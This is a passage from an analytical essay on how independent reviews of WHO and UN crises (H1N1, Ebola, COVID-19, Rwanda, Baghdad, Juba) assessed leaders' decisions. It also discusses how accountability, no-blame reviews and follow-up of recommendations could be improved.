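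WHO handled the explanation much worse. One of its online documents said that pandemics caused "enormous numbers of deaths and illness", which contradicted the official definition. WHO then altered some of its documents without notice, which made it look as if the organization had secretly changed the definition to fit a mild virus. After announcing Phase 6, it also stopped holding routine press conferences on the pandemic. Its process for taking advice was faulty too, because it consulted only some of the Emergency Committee's members before moving from Phase 4 to Phase 5.

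Readers of the report could therefore reach almost opposite verdicts. Cheng (2011), in *WHO's response to swine flu pandemic flawed*, wrote for the Associated Press that the committee had "slammed mistakes" by WHO. In her speech to the committee, which the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy reproduced, Chan quoted the lines that rejected claims of commercial influence. She added that, since the committee thought WHO had answered attacks on its integrity too weakly, she hoped she was now responding "with sufficient vigour". Both accounts had a basis in the text. A review can limit such selective reading by giving separate verdicts on the decision and on how the organization took advice and explained itself.

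### 2014: why did the Ebola alarm come so late?

Chan declared the Ebola emergency on 8 August 2014, almost five months after the outbreak had taken hold in West Africa, according to Medical Xpress' *Experts denounce WHO's slow Ebola response* (2015). By May 2015 the epidemic had infected more than 26,000 people and killed more than 11,000 of them.

Besides calling the delay unjustifiable, the Ebola Interim Assessment Panel said in its final report that declaring an emergency can bring a Director-General into conflict with governments and therefore requires "independent and courageous decision-making". It found that this had been absent in the early months. That comes close to a personal criticism of Chan, although the panel directed it at both her and the WHO secretariat.

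The panel then listed causes of the delay under five headings, from conditions in the affected countries to WHO's culture. It did not separate causes that excuse a head from causes that count against one. The table sorts the main causes by what each would suggest about Chan's decision.

| Cause named by the panel | What it would suggest about the head |
|---|---|
| Poor surveillance, hidden cases and conflicting definitions of a case | She had unreliable information |
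| Some national authorities denied cases at first | She had unreliable information and faced resistance |
| Earlier Ebola outbreaks had been small and contained | She had some reason to expect this one to fade |
| Information did not flow well inside WHO | Warnings may not have reached her, though she ran the organization |
| WHO worried about challenging governments | WHO saw a danger and held back |
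| WHO worried about damage to the affected countries' trade and economies | WHO held back for a reason with some merit |
| Critics had attacked WHO for its H1N1 declaration | WHO held back partly because of its own reputation |

The first three causes would make a late decision more understandable. The last three suggest that people at WHO knew enough to consider raising the alarm and chose to wait. The panel called the worries about trade "understandable" and the delay "unjustifiable", but did not explain how much weight those worries deserved.

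How much of this Chan was responsible for depends on whether warnings reached her. Experienced staff at headquarters and in the Regional Office for Africa, some of them back from the field, had sent messages about how serious the outbreak was. The panel concluded that either the messages had not reached senior leaders or the leaders had not recognized their significance. Chan was responsible for a poorly run organization if the messages never reached her, and also for the decision not to act if she read them.

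Emails and meeting records could probably have settled the matter for at least some of the messages. When the panel's first report came out, Barbara Stocking sidestepped questions about whether Chan or her staff bore personal responsibility. "The world failed," she told reporters, according to Medical Xpress. Her answer was consistent with the panel's wish for a learning exercise, but it means the evidence supports the verdict of unjustifiable delay much better against WHO than against Chan.

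In discussing the declaration, the panel also never said when Chan should have acted or what information she had at that point. WHO called the outbreak "unprecedented" at a press conference in April, and the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières was also giving early warnings. A reviewer could have listed the case numbers and field reports available on each of those dates and asked whether a competent head could still have waited. Without that exercise, readers can't check a judgment of character such as "courage".

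An earlier declaration would probably have helped, but it's hard to say how much. WHO's judgements about the declaration delayed many of its emergency procedures. Country offices complained of slow or missing emergency payments when they had almost no money for any activities. An alarm in May or June might have brought funds and staff sooner. The regional office badly needed the help because its core team for outbreaks and emergencies had fewer than 10 people for the whole region.

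An earlier alarm would have left other failures in place. The panel reported that WHO took until August or September to recognize that controlling the disease required a combination of surveillance, community engagement and proper care for patients. Early public messages stressed that no treatment existed, which made people less willing to cooperate. An earlier alarm would not have corrected those messages by itself, and it might have brought forward the restrictions on travel and trade, and with them the shortage of staff and supplies. The panel did not estimate how many cases or deaths an earlier declaration would have prevented.

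### What Chan could have done without declaring an emergency

The panel blamed part of the problem on the Regulations, under which the Director-General faces a "binary decision" about whether there is an international health emergency. It therefore wanted an intermediate level of alert. CIDRAP's *WHO independent panel calls out Ebola response flaws* went further and reported that the process for declaring an emergency had caused the delays. The panel's own text attributes the late declaration to WHO, but its complaint about the binary decision made it easy to blame the process instead.

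David Fidler, a professor and a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, objected in a commentary for Chatham House that Chan already had a middle option. She could have called the Emergency Committee and asked whether the outbreak was an emergency, as she had done repeatedly over MERS. Fidler argued that calling such a meeting is itself a way to warn the world that a disease is serious. The MERS meetings had kept that disease on the international agenda and produced information and guidance for governments. He wrote that the panel did not explain why Chan had failed to take this smaller step because it concentrated on the declaration.

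The text of the Regulations mostly supports Fidler. One of the committee's tasks under Article 48 is to advise the Director-General, on request, on whether an event is an emergency. That task would make little sense if the committee could meet only after the Director-General had decided. Article 12 supports him less, because the procedure it describes begins when the Director-General already considers that an emergency is occurring. A cautious lawyer could therefore have advised Chan to wait until she held that view, but WHO had not read the article so strictly for MERS.

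The panel was still right that the smaller step has fewer legal effects. The Director-General issues temporary recommendations only after declaring an emergency. A meeting of experts does not oblige governments to do anything, and it might frighten some into closing their borders. Fidler's option could not have replaced a declaration, but it would have raised awareness and given Chan a public expert opinion to rely on if a government objected.

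His objection narrows the case against Chan but also strengthens it. A late declaration can result from a hard choice between the danger of an epidemic and the damage that an alarm does to poor countries. Her failure even to ask the experts is harder to excuse, because asking would have done much less damage and she had done it before. The panel should have questioned her most closely about that decision.

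### 2020: the eight days before the COVID-19 alarm

The Independent Panel did much more than the Ebola panel to establish what WHO knew on each date. The main events in its chronology are these:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2019 | WHO learned by three routes of a cluster of unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan, China |
| 3 January 2020 | WHO asked China to verify the reports; Chinese officials gave details of the first 44 cases |
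| 5 January | WHO alerted all governments and published its first outbreak notice |
| 13 January | Thailand confirmed the first case outside China |
| 20 January | Chinese experts announced that people were infecting one another |
| 22–23 January | The Emergency Committee met and split on whether to recommend a declaration; Wuhan went into lockdown on the 23rd, with 830 cases and 25 deaths reported |
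| 30 January | The committee recommended a declaration and Tedros made it, with 98 cases in 18 countries outside China |
| 11 March | WHO described COVID-19 as a pandemic |

The panel concluded that the outbreak had probably met the criteria for an emergency by 22 January. It first set out four conditions: serious impact on public health, an unusual or unexpected event, a significant risk of international spread, and a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions. An event that meets two of them is a potential emergency, and a state must report it to WHO. The Regulations do not say that such an event automatically becomes a declared emergency, so the panel needed a further argument to move from China's duty to report the outbreak to Tedros's decision on declaring an emergency. Most of that argument rests on the announcement of 20 January, because by then WHO knew that the virus was spreading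 between people and had reached other countries.

The epidemic grew quickly during the delay, with reported deaths in China rising from 25 on 23 January to 170 by the end of the month. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response looked for reasons in its *Second Report on Progress* (2021), which drew on hundreds of documents and almost 100 interviews. It found it "not clear" why the committee had met only in the third week of January or why it could not agree at first, The Journal (2021) reported. The panel's main report that May recorded the disagreement again but did not explain it.

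Tedros could have declared an emergency on 23 January even though the committee was split. The panel described the Director-General's final authority as applying when the committee recommends a declaration, but the committee only advises, and in May 2026 he declared an emergency before it had met. Instead of declaring one in January, he travelled to China, and the committee met again when he returned.

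Waiting may have been reasonable. Experts who were only half persuaded were a weak basis for WHO's highest alert, and a visit to China could have produced better information or more cooperation from its government. To test that explanation, reviewers would need to know what Tedros expected to learn there, what he did learn, and whether it changed his mind or only the committee's. The panel's account of the declaration includes none of this. The delay would be harder to defend under a precautionary standard, because he already had evidence that a new respiratory virus was spreading between people and across borders.

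Fidler's point about Ebola applies here too. Tedros could have called the committee after the case in Thailand on 13 January, nine days before its first meeting. The evidence of spread between people was still incomplete, and the experts might well have advised against a declaration, but they could have told governments what to prepare for.

The panel's own evidence suggests that raising the alarm on 22 January would, by itself, have changed little. Most governments did not respond forcefully when the emergency was declared on 30 January. Many took concerted action only in March, after WHO had used the word "pandemic" and hospitals were beginning to fill. The panel called February 2020 "a lost month". The governments that acted early, a few of them before they had a confirmed case, fared much better. An earlier declaration might have persuaded a few more to do the same, but most were waiting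 to see how serious the disease would be.

The panel's criticism of WHO's January advice is more important. WHO told countries that the virus might be passing between people and recommended precautions for health workers. The panel thought WHO could also have told them to assume that it was. Countries outside China at first tested only people who had symptoms and had recently been in Wuhan, so they could easily miss local spread. A stronger warning might have led some of them to test more widely, and WHO could have given it without waiting for the committee.

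This criticism is less open to hindsight bias than it may seem, because the panel based its rule on what scientists already knew about respiratory infections and limited it to outbreaks caused by a new pathogen of this type. Reviewers could test such a rule on earlier outbreaks, including those that faded away. If it would have produced dozens of false warnings, Tedros had a good reason not to follow it, but if it would have produced only two or three, WHO should have adopted it before 2020. The panel did not publish such a count with its argument, so its case for precaution is plausible but incomplete.

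### How criticism of one alarm can delay the next

The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel named the earlier criticism of WHO's H1N1 declaration as one cause of the Ebola delay. In the calculation above, a needless alarm did one-twentieth of the harm of a missed emergency, so a head should have acted once the probability of an emergency reached about 5%. If months of accusations make the head fear a needless alarm as much as a missed emergency, the threshold rises to 50%, even though the danger to the public is the same.

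The evidence that this happened in 2014 is thin. The criticism is one item in a long list, and the panel cited no document or witness for it. The timing does fit, because Chan led WHO in both emergencies and had defended its conduct over H1N1 in person only three years before Ebola. The influenza committee had already rejected the worst accusations, so if the panel was right, the committee's favourable report did not undo the effect of the attacks.

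Criticism doesn't always push a head to the opposite error. The Ebola panel condemned delay as strongly as any WHO review has, but less than five years later Tedros waited for his committee to agree. His early declaration in 2026 could be a delayed reaction to both cases, although he gave other reasons for it.

Reviewers can reduce the risk of making heads hesitate in the next emergency if they are precise about what they criticize. The influenza committee's best-supported complaints were that names were kept secret, conflicts of interest were badly managed and severity was described confusingly. A head can correct all of these without raising the alarm any later. But the public argument was mostly about whether WHO should have raised the alarm at all, and the obvious lesson from it was to wait longer next time.

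It would also help if reviewers published the earliest date on which they would have defended raising the alarm and the latest on which they would have excused not raising it. The Independent Panel came close to giving the second date for COVID-19, 22 January, but did not give the first. The Ebola panel gave neither. Publishing both dates would show the next head that acting early can be as defensible as waiting. Reviewers would also have to consider whether the two dates are so close together that hardly anyone could have decided between them.

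## Turning findings into consequences for the leader

No Director-General lost the job because of the WHO reviews. UN reviewers have been more willing to criticize senior officials by name, and Secretary-General Kofi Annan removed two officials they had criticized after the 2003 bombing of the UN's headquarters in Baghdad. He kept his deputy, and the reviewers cleared Annan himself.

### What happened to WHO's Directors-General

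The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel found that courageous decision-making had been absent early in the epidemic. It was convinced that WHO needed fundamental changes, particularly in "leadership and decision-making processes", but it did not discuss whether those changes required a different leader. It assumed in its recommendations that Margaret Chan would stay as Director-General. The panel asked her to set up the independent board that would oversee the emergency centre it wanted WHO to create, and it mentioned the election of a new Director-General in 2017 only because the winner would inherit the centre.

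The panel could have argued for keeping Chan because the epidemic was not yet over and an early contest for her job would have distracted both WHO and its member states. It did not make this argument, so a reader can't tell whether it thought her failings were minor or thought judging them was someone else's job.

The Independent Panel on COVID-19 put most of the blame on member states, not on WHO or its senior management, according to Health Policy Watch's *Sweeping Report on COVID Pandemic*. In *WHO 'needs more powers' says independent panel co-chair Helen Clark* (Ravelo, 2021), experts said the panel had stopped short of holding any government, organization or individual accountable. Member states gave Tedros a second term in 2022, a year after the panel reported. The vote is weak evidence of what they thought of his decisions in January 2020, since it covered his whole record.

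### The proposal for a single seven-year term

The Independent Panel did propose one change to the Director-General's own position. PBS's *International panel calls for overhaul of pandemic preparedness efforts* reported that the panel wanted a single seven-year term, instead of up to two five-year terms, to protect the Director-General's independence. A Director-General who wants a second term needs votes from the same governments that an alarm may embarrass or harm economically. Tedros was in that position in January 2020, although there is no evidence that it affected his timing.

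Chan's record counts against the proposal. She faced no further election when Ebola broke out, yet the Ebola panel still found a lack of independence and courage. Tedros made his unusually early declaration of May 2026 in his second term, which fits the theory better. Two cases can't settle the matter, but Chan's suggests that a head may fear governments for reasons other than re-election, such as the organization's need for their money and for permission to work in their countries.

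A single term would also remove the only time member states have to vote on a serving head. Governments that adopted it would need another way to act on a bad review, or a head who failed in the first year could stay for six more years.

They have not adopted it. WHO still chooses a Director-General every five years, according to *Selecting The Next WHO Director-General* (2026), and the Health Assembly will vote on Tedros's successor in May 2027. The candidates will first answer questions from member states in webcast hearings. Governments could ask each candidate there how they would have handled the Ebola warnings of 2014, which would at least make some use of the reviews in choosing a leader.

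### Rwanda: criticism by name, without sanctions

In 1994, extremists in Rwanda killed about 800,000 people in roughly 100 days while a UN peacekeeping force was in the country. Kofi Annan, who ran the UN's peacekeeping department during the killings, had become Secretary-General by March 1999, when he proposed an independent inquiry. He appointed Ingvar Carlsson, a former prime minister of Sweden, to lead it with a former South Korean foreign minister and a retired Nigerian general. The inquiry was given six months and promised unrestricted access to UN documents and staff.

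Much of the inquiry's criticism of individuals concerned a cable of 11 January 1994. In it, Roméo Dallaire, the force's commander, told New York that an informant in a militia had orders to register all Tutsi in Kigali and suspected the purpose was to exterminate them. The informant also offered to show the force a weapons cache. Annan and his deputy, Iqbal Riza, believed a raid on the cache would exceed the force's mandate. The inquiry did not criticize that reading, because the Security Council had deliberately weakened the relevant passage of the mandate. But it faulted them for not briefing Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali or the Council, and faulted Dallaire for addressing the cable only to the military adviser. It also found it "incomprehensible" that officials had not done more to follow up the warning.

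The United Nations inquiry also criticized Boutros-Ghali. He was away from New York for much of the key period of the genocide, and the inquiry thought he could have done more to persuade the Council to reinforce the troops. Jacques-Roger Booh Booh, his representative in Rwanda, seemed to have provided too little political leadership. These findings are more useful than the Ebola panel's remark about courage because most of them concern something a particular person did or failed to do, and a reader can look at the same cable and disagree.

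The inquiry named individuals, but it also described the disaster as a failure of the UN as a whole and criticized governments for lacking the will to send troops. In April 2000, Carlsson told the Security Council that its members had had the power to prevent at least some of the tragedy (United Nations, 2000).

The inquiry recommended an action plan against genocide and improvements in early warning and the flow of information to the Council. None of its recommendations dealt with the people it had criticized. Annan was one of them, as The Independent's *UN pilloried for failure over Rwanda genocide* noted, but he was still Secretary-General in 2004. Under its terms of reference, the inquiry was to provide facts, conclusions and lessons, and it submitted its report to Annan. By then, five years after the genocide, Boutros-Ghali was running the organization of French-speaking countries and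 the UN could no longer have removed him.

### Baghdad: one panel for the system, another for the people

On 19 August 2003, a bomb at the UN's headquarters in Baghdad killed 22 people, including the head of the mission, Sergio Vieira de Mello. On 22 September, Annan appointed a panel led by former Finnish president Martti Ahtisaari. The panel reported about four weeks later and called the UN's security management system "dysfunctional". When reporters asked why the panel held nobody accountable, Ahtisaari answered that it had not been its duty to investigate individual decisions and that the report was "not a name-calling exercise", according to the United Nations' *Press Briefing by Chairman of Panel on Security of UN Staff* (2003).

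The panel considered the breaches of security rules so serious that it asked for a separate, independent audit and for personal accountability (USINFO, 2003). On 10 November, Annan set up a second panel under Gerald Walzer, a former UN deputy high commissioner for refugees, to examine the responsibility of everyone involved. Tun Myat, the UN's security coordinator, and Ramiro Lopes da Silva, the official responsible for staff security in Iraq, asked to step aside while it worked, according to the United Nations. Walzer's panel interviewed more than 140 people, some more than once, according to UN News' *Annan set to receive accountability report on UN security in Iraq*, and reported on 3 March 2004.

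Later that month Annan announced what he would do. The United Nations' *Statement attributable to the Spokesman for the Secretary-General* lists these measures, here in rough order of seniority:

- Louise Fréchette, the Deputy Secretary-General, received a letter expressing disappointment and regret. She offered to resign and Annan refused.
- The heads of UN funds and programmes with staff in Iraq received letters criticizing them for ignoring limits on staff numbers.
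- Myat had to resign from the UN.
- Lopes da Silva lost his post as an assistant secretary-general and returned to a lower grade at the World Food Programme, with no future responsibility for security.
- The security management team in Iraq received a reprimand.
- The field security officer moved to a job unrelated to security.
- Two administrators faced misconduct proceedings over their failure to fit blast-resistant film to the building's windows.

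Fréchette had chaired the steering group that handled the return of UN staff to Baghdad in May 2003. Walzer's panel concluded that the group lacked "due care and diligence", in the words of UN News' *Panel finds senior officials lax in ensuring UN's safe return to Iraq* (2004). The group should have asked searching questions about a plan to send staff in without the usual security assessment. Annan refused Fréchette's resignation because he considered the group's failures collective. According to the United Nations' *Press Briefing on Iraq Security Accountability* (2004), his spokesman, Fred Eckhard, said Myat's case was different because Myat had a specific duty to advise on security, so responsibility rested with him.

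Eckhard's distinction makes sense for ordinary members of a committee, but less so for its chair, who can make sure somebody asks the obvious question. The distinction also gives senior officials a reason to take risky decisions in groups. Ahtisaari had warned in October that steering groups often blurred the chain of command.

The panel also cleared Annan. He had decided to send staff back on the unanimous recommendation of his senior officials, and nobody had told him it departed from standard practice. After a bomb attack on the Jordanian embassy in Baghdad, he had also phoned Vieira de Mello to ask whether the danger was growing, and Vieira de Mello had told him it was too early to say.

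This is a reasonable defence, because a head cannot personally check every plan. But the panel criticized the steering group for failing to ask questions that Annan had not asked either. Perhaps asking them was the group's job and not his. The panel was poorly placed to draw that distinction, because Annan had appointed it and three of its four members had worked for the UN or still did. A critic quoted by RFE/RL complained that nobody ever addressed the roles of the more senior people.

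### Algiers and Juba

The UN again used two stages after a car bomb killed 17 of its staff in Algeria in December 2007. The first panel, led by the diplomat Lakhdar Brahimi, examined security arrangements and found "ample evidence" that several staff in the security chain of command had failed to respond properly. David Veness, the head of UN safety and security, resigned over that report, when a separate report on responsibility was still about six weeks away, according to The Washington Times (2008). The UN had planned to separate learning from blame, but the most prominent resignation came before the second stage was complete.

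In July 2016, fighting broke out in Juba, the capital of South Sudan, around the UN peacekeeping mission's main base. Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon asked the retired general Patrick Cammaert to review the mission's conduct and, if necessary, recommend action on staff who had underperformed. Cammaert's team interviewed 67 people and reported "a lack of leadership on the part of key senior Mission personnel", according to the summary attached to *Letter dated 1 November 2016 from the Secretary-General* (Ban, 2016).

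According to the summary, which identifies officials by post, the Force Commander put the commander of the Chinese battalion in charge of all the troops at the base while he still commanded his own battalion. The Force Commander also ordered him to keep a command link to a sector headquarters that the fighting had cut off. Troops received conflicting orders. When government soldiers attacked an aid workers' compound 1.2 kilometres away, every contingent refused to send a rescue force.

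Leaving out the Force Commander's name offers little protection in such a case because a mission has only one. The findings on individuals could also work in their favour. Cammaert's team recorded that the mission's civilian head had strongly objected to stationing more than 1,000 opposition fighters less than a kilometre from the base. A review that blamed only "the mission" would have left out that objection.

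Ban promised to hold the mission's "civilian and uniformed leadership" more accountable, according to the United Nations' *Troubled by Report's Findings on July Violence, Secretary-General Pledges Greater Accountability*. The statement did not specify which leaders he meant or what consequences they would face.

| Review | Most senior person or office criticized | Finding | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
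| Rwanda inquiry, 1999 | Boutros-Ghali, former Secretary-General; also Annan, the serving one, for his earlier conduct | Boutros-Ghali could have argued harder for more troops; Annan did not pass on a grave warning | No sanctions recommended; Annan stayed in office |
| Ahtisaari panel on Baghdad, 2003 | No individual | The security system was dysfunctional | A second panel on individual responsibility |
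| Walzer panel on Baghdad, 2004 | Fréchette, Deputy Secretary-General, as chair of the steering group | The group lacked due care and diligence | A letter; Annan refused her resignation but removed two officials below her |
| Brahimi panel on Algiers, 2008 | Several staff in the security chain of command | They failed to respond properly | The head of UN security resigned |
| Ebola panel, 2015 | The Director-General, together with WHO's staff | Courageous decision-making was absent | Chan served out her term |
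| Cammaert investigation on Juba, 2016 | Key senior mission personnel, including the Force Commander | Lack of leadership and confused command | Ban promised greater accountability |
| Independent Panel on COVID-19, 2021 | No individual held accountable | Most of the blame lay with member states | Tedros received a second term |

In the Baghdad case, where the full list of sanctions is public, the most senior person dismissed was Myat, the security chief, who reported directly to the Secretary-General. Security chiefs are unusually vulnerable to blame because their duty is easy to describe and a bombing is plain evidence that something went wrong. A head's duties are broader, so a subordinate nearly always had a more specific duty to notice the problem.

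### The case for a no-blame review

A no-blame review is meant only to prevent a repetition and leaves personal fault to another procedure. The usual model is the aircraft accident investigation. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, its sole objective is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability.

Suppose a pilot misread an instrument before a crash. If she admits it, investigators may discover that the instrument is badly designed and get it changed in every aircraft of that type. But if the admission could end her career, she has a reason to say she doesn't remember, and other pilots will keep misreading the instrument. The same could be true of an official who received a warning about Ebola and did not pass it on. The official's colleagues may also keep quiet out of loyalty, even when they have nothing to fear themselves.

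Candour matters most where there are no documents. The Rwanda inquiry reported that UN officials in New York and Kigali regularly supplemented their cables with telephone calls, but the archives contain very little about those calls. In Juba, an aid worker trapped in the compound telephoned UN security, and the officer who answered was dismissive and never called her back. UN security had not logged the call, and Cammaert's team could not identify the officer. Someone probably knew who was on duty that night. A promise not to punish anyone might have brought that person forward, though it might also have made no difference.

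Supporters of no-blame reviews can also argue that removing the head often leaves the causes of a failure in place. A new Director-General in 2015 would have faced the same shortage of emergency staff, and governments would still have ignored WHO's travel advice. Think Global Health's *WHO Elections* makes a similar argument about WHO in 2026. In its account, no single actor caused the disorder in global health, because governments and donors set up competing bodies that WHO is supposed to coordinate but neither controls nor funds.

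### The case for naming people

The opposing view is that a review without names lets everyone responsible blame "the system". The head can accept every criticism of the organization's culture without admitting to any bad decision. Member states benefit too if they have failings to hide. If a panel then recommends a larger budget and better coordination, the person who ran the organization badly may end up with more money and staff.

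The aviation comparison is also weaker than it looks. Accident investigators describe what the crew did wrong, even when they leave out names, so a no-blame report need not be vague about conduct. They can also leave blame to others, because airlines can dismiss pilots, regulators can withdraw their licences and courts can hear claims from the families. WHO's immunity leaves little room for the courts, and nobody held a second inquiry into Chan's part in the Ebola delay, so a panel that declined to judge her left the question of her responsibility unanswered. Eckhard likewise confirmed in 2004 that everyone identified in the Baghdad report was immune from prosecution because they had been carrying out official duties.

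The record gives only modest support to the claim that a no-blame approach produces better information. The Ebola panel took that approach but could not establish whether the field warnings had reached WHO's senior leaders. Walzer's panel put people's careers at risk but worked out who had endorsed the flawed plan and who had failed to question it. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since Walzer had nearly four months, a narrower question and Ahtisaari's findings to start from. But it suggests that time and a precise question matter at least as much as a promise not to blame anyone.

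In the Rwanda case, too, the main witnesses spoke to the inquiry despite the prospect of criticism. The list of interviewees published with the report includes Boutros-Ghali, Annan, Booh Booh and Dallaire (United Nations, 1999). They may have been guarded, but the inquiry could partly make up for that because it had the cables.

On balance, a no-blame review suits junior and middle-ranking staff much better than the head. There are many of them, their information is hard to get in any other way, and a mistake by one of them often reveals a weakness that would lead others to make mistakes too. The head is one person, whose important decisions should be documented. He or she also accepted special powers with the job and has to be able to explain how he or she used them.

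### Making a two-stage procedure work

Splitting the review in two, as the UN did after the Baghdad bombing, lets staff speak to the first panel without fear and still leaves a way to judge individuals. Annan made his decisions a little over seven months after the bombing, which is less time than the influenza committee took to write one report on WHO. But the UN's process had weaknesses that another organization could avoid.

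The main difficulty is that witnesses in the first stage know a second will follow. If the first panel may hand over its interview notes, they cannot rely on its promise of a no-blame review. The two panels should therefore share documents and the chronology, but not what individual witnesses said. The second panel would have to interview people again and warn them that their answers may count against them or others. This takes time and some evidence will be lost, but staff will soon stop trusting first-stage panels if one breaks its word.

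In the Baghdad case, Ahtisaari's panel asked for the second stage, which worked well because its members had seen the evidence and wouldn't be judging the case themselves. If only governments could start a second stage, a few hostile ones might use it to harass a head they disliked, while a head with sole power to start one would rarely open it into their own conduct. A reasonable rule would oblige the board to open a second stage whenever the first panel reports evidence of a serious personal failure, and to explain publicly if it opens one without such a finding.

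Annan appointed both Baghdad panels and decided the sanctions, with advice from senior officials who had not been involved. This was tolerable for judging a building manager but much less so for judging his own deputy. It also meant that he received the verdict on his own conduct. A panel that judges the head of an organization should report directly to its board or assembly.

Myat and Lopes da Silva set a useful example by stepping aside during the inquiry. The head of an organization can hardly do that in the middle of an emergency, and forcing one out before any finding would amount to punishment. But the head can hand over everything connected with the review, including staff discipline and the release of documents, to a deputy who played no part in the disputed decisions.

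### The right of reply

Reviewers should give anyone they criticize a chance to respond before publication. This right of reply is partly a matter of fairness, since published criticism can end a career and people with no access to a court can do little about it afterwards. It also helps reviewers catch mistakes, because the head of the organization may know of a phone call or legal opinion they didn't find that explains an odd decision.

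An interview doesn't fully give a leader the chance to respond to findings, because the leader may not yet know what the reviewers will conclude. The Rwanda inquiry did include some of Boutros-Ghali's answers in its report. He said that nobody had shown him the January cable until later, and he argued that his spokesman had made his support for reinforcing the troops clear to the press. The inquiry still concluded that he could have done more in the Council, but readers can weigh that conclusion against his argument because the report includes both.

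Chan had a better opportunity to reply in 2011, when she responded in person to the influenza committee's draft. But she had also appointed the committee, and few of her subordinates could have expected the same hearing. In the Baghdad case, the two administrators faced a standard disciplinary procedure, while the announcement of Myat's removal mentioned no comparable step. Senior officials need a right of reply as much as junior ones do, particularly when the organization wants to show the press a quick result.

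Heads can easily use the right of reply to delay or soften a report. They have lawyers and staff, and may threaten to contest every sentence. To limit this, reviewers can send each person only the passages about them and the evidence for those passages, and allow perhaps three weeks for an answer. Reviewers should correct errors of fact, decide for themselves whether to change a judgement, and publish the reply as an annex if the person wants that. Keeping a record for the board of the changes made at this stage would discourage private bargaining over the wording.

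### Who can dismiss a head

Annan could ask Myat to resign because Myat worked for him. Nobody has that kind of authority over a Secretary-General. Under the UN Charter, the General Assembly appoints the Secretary-General on the recommendation of the Security Council, but the Charter does not set out a procedure for removal. At WHO, the Health Assembly would decide whether to end a Director-General's appointment early, and its members may have contributed to the failure.

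Governments can replace a head when enough of them want to, as they did at the fusion project ITER, but they may do so for the wrong reasons. A prompt alarm may anger them, and if dismissal were easy, the next head would have another reason to delay raising one. It therefore makes sense to require both a large majority of member states and an independent finding of serious personal failure, which should not include honest decisions that turned out badly.

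Boards should also have options short of dismissal, because a board that can only remove the head or do nothing will usually do nothing. The Baghdad list shows how many such options exist. A board could publish a formal reprimand of the head, require a second signature on certain emergency decisions for a year, or state that it will not support reappointment. It could also vote to accept the head's explanation and publish its reasons. Any of these would force governments to take a position on the findings, which the WHO reviews never required them to do.

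## Following recommendations through and checking them in the next emergency

Governments can decide within months what to do about an organization's head, but carrying out a review's recommendations can take ten years or more. WHO mostly made the changes it could make itself, while those that needed a lot of governments' money mostly did not happen. In the 2026 Ebola epidemic, a hard test of the changes, Tedros raised the alarm far sooner than Chan had in 2014, yet more than 6,000 people had died by the end of November.

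### How to tell whether a review changed anything

Whoever follows up a review needs to record, for each recommendation, what the reviewers asked for, who had to do it, what that person or body did, and how the organization behaved in the next emergency. The last of these matters most, because an organization can adopt a rule or open an office and still behave as before.

For example, the influenza committee proposed a WHO emergency fund in 2011, which may explain why the Ebola panel's terms of reference named a fund before the panel had begun work. WHO opened the fund, but only governments and other donors could fill it. On 20 May 2026, three days after declaring the Ebola emergency, Tedros told reporters that he had approved $3.9 million from the fund (WHO, 2026). WHO did better on this point than in 2014, when country offices complained of slow or missing emergency payments.

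The improvement had limits. The sum was small for an epidemic that would need nearly 2,000 treatment beds by November. That month the agencies running the response said that late pay for frontline workers was causing tension and slowing the work, according to allAfrica's *Six Months On, Accessing Hard-to-Reach Communities Key to Halting Ebola Outbreak* (2026). They did not say who was paying late, so the fault may lie outside WHO. A follow-up that checked only whether the fund had been created would have missed these problems.

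Reviewers can make the checking easier by writing specific recommendations. A recommendation to send the first money within 48 hours of a field team's request is easy to check, whereas nobody can show that an organization has failed to "strengthen coordination". The record should also distinguish recommendations that governments rejected from those that were neglected. Governments that vote against a proposal have taken a position, and they may be right, since a panel that worked for four months will have made some bad recommendations. Neglect is harder to defend because nobody has given a reason for it.

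### The *BMJ* audit of 2017

The best early check on the Ebola reviews was *Post-Ebola reforms*, an analysis by Moon, Leigh and colleagues published in the *BMJ* in January 2017. By then more than 40 reviews of the Ebola response had appeared. The team selected seven because they dealt with problems beyond a single organization, country or sector, had authors from varied backgrounds, and were publicly available. It then grouped the recommendations by theme and tried to find out what had happened to each.

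Three of the seven reports came from bodies WHO commissioned: the Ebola Interim Assessment Panel, the IHR Review Committee under Didier Houssin, and an advisory group on WHO's emergency work. The UN Secretary-General's panel wrote another. The other three came from the US National Academy of Medicine, a panel convened by Harvard and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, and a team led by the epidemiologist Francesco Checchi. The first criterion was applied loosely, since the Ebola Interim Assessment Panel concentrated on WHO.

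The seven reports largely agreed on what had gone wrong and what to do about it, but governments were much slower to pay for the changes. WHO wanted $100 million for its emergency fund and had received $31.5 million, much of it already committed to other crises. It had also asked for $1.24 billion for its emergencies programme and for particular emergencies. By December 2016 member states had provided about 41% of that, leaving a gap of roughly $730 million.

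Moon and colleagues found more progress on checking whether countries were prepared. Countries had previously assessed their own ability to detect and fight outbreaks, and the Ebola reviewers did not trust the results. In February 2016 WHO issued a tool for assessments by outsiders. Within a year, 34 countries had been assessed, including those that had used an earlier version of the tool. Another 31 were scheduled for 2017, and 129 had no date. Assessments alone do not improve a country's capacities, however. Moon and colleagues cited an estimate that adequate capacities worldwide would cost $3.4 billion a year, and found that nobody was systematically tracking what was spent on them.

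The seven reports broadly agreed that governments should stop imposing needless travel and trade restrictions. The UN agencies concerned had held discussions but announced nothing. The paper found no new transparency policy or organization-wide accountability system inside WHO, and predicted that any deeper reform would fall to the next Director-General.

An unusual weakness of the audit is that 16 of its 17 authors had, by their own declarations of interest, worked on at least one of the seven reports. Suerie Moon had directed the study by the Harvard and London panel, and Ilona Kickbusch had sat on the Ebola Interim Assessment Panel. They were unlikely to decide that the recommendations had been wrong. The agreement between the reports is also less impressive because some people worked on more than one of them. Lawrence Gostin, a professor of health law, served on two of the bodies. The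 financial figures are more reliable because they do not depend on anyone's opinion of the proposals.

The audit also came early, only a year and a half after the Ebola panel's final report. That was long enough to pay into a fund but not to negotiate a treaty, so the audit's findings on the slower reforms needed checking again later.

### The Independent Panel's reports on its own proposals

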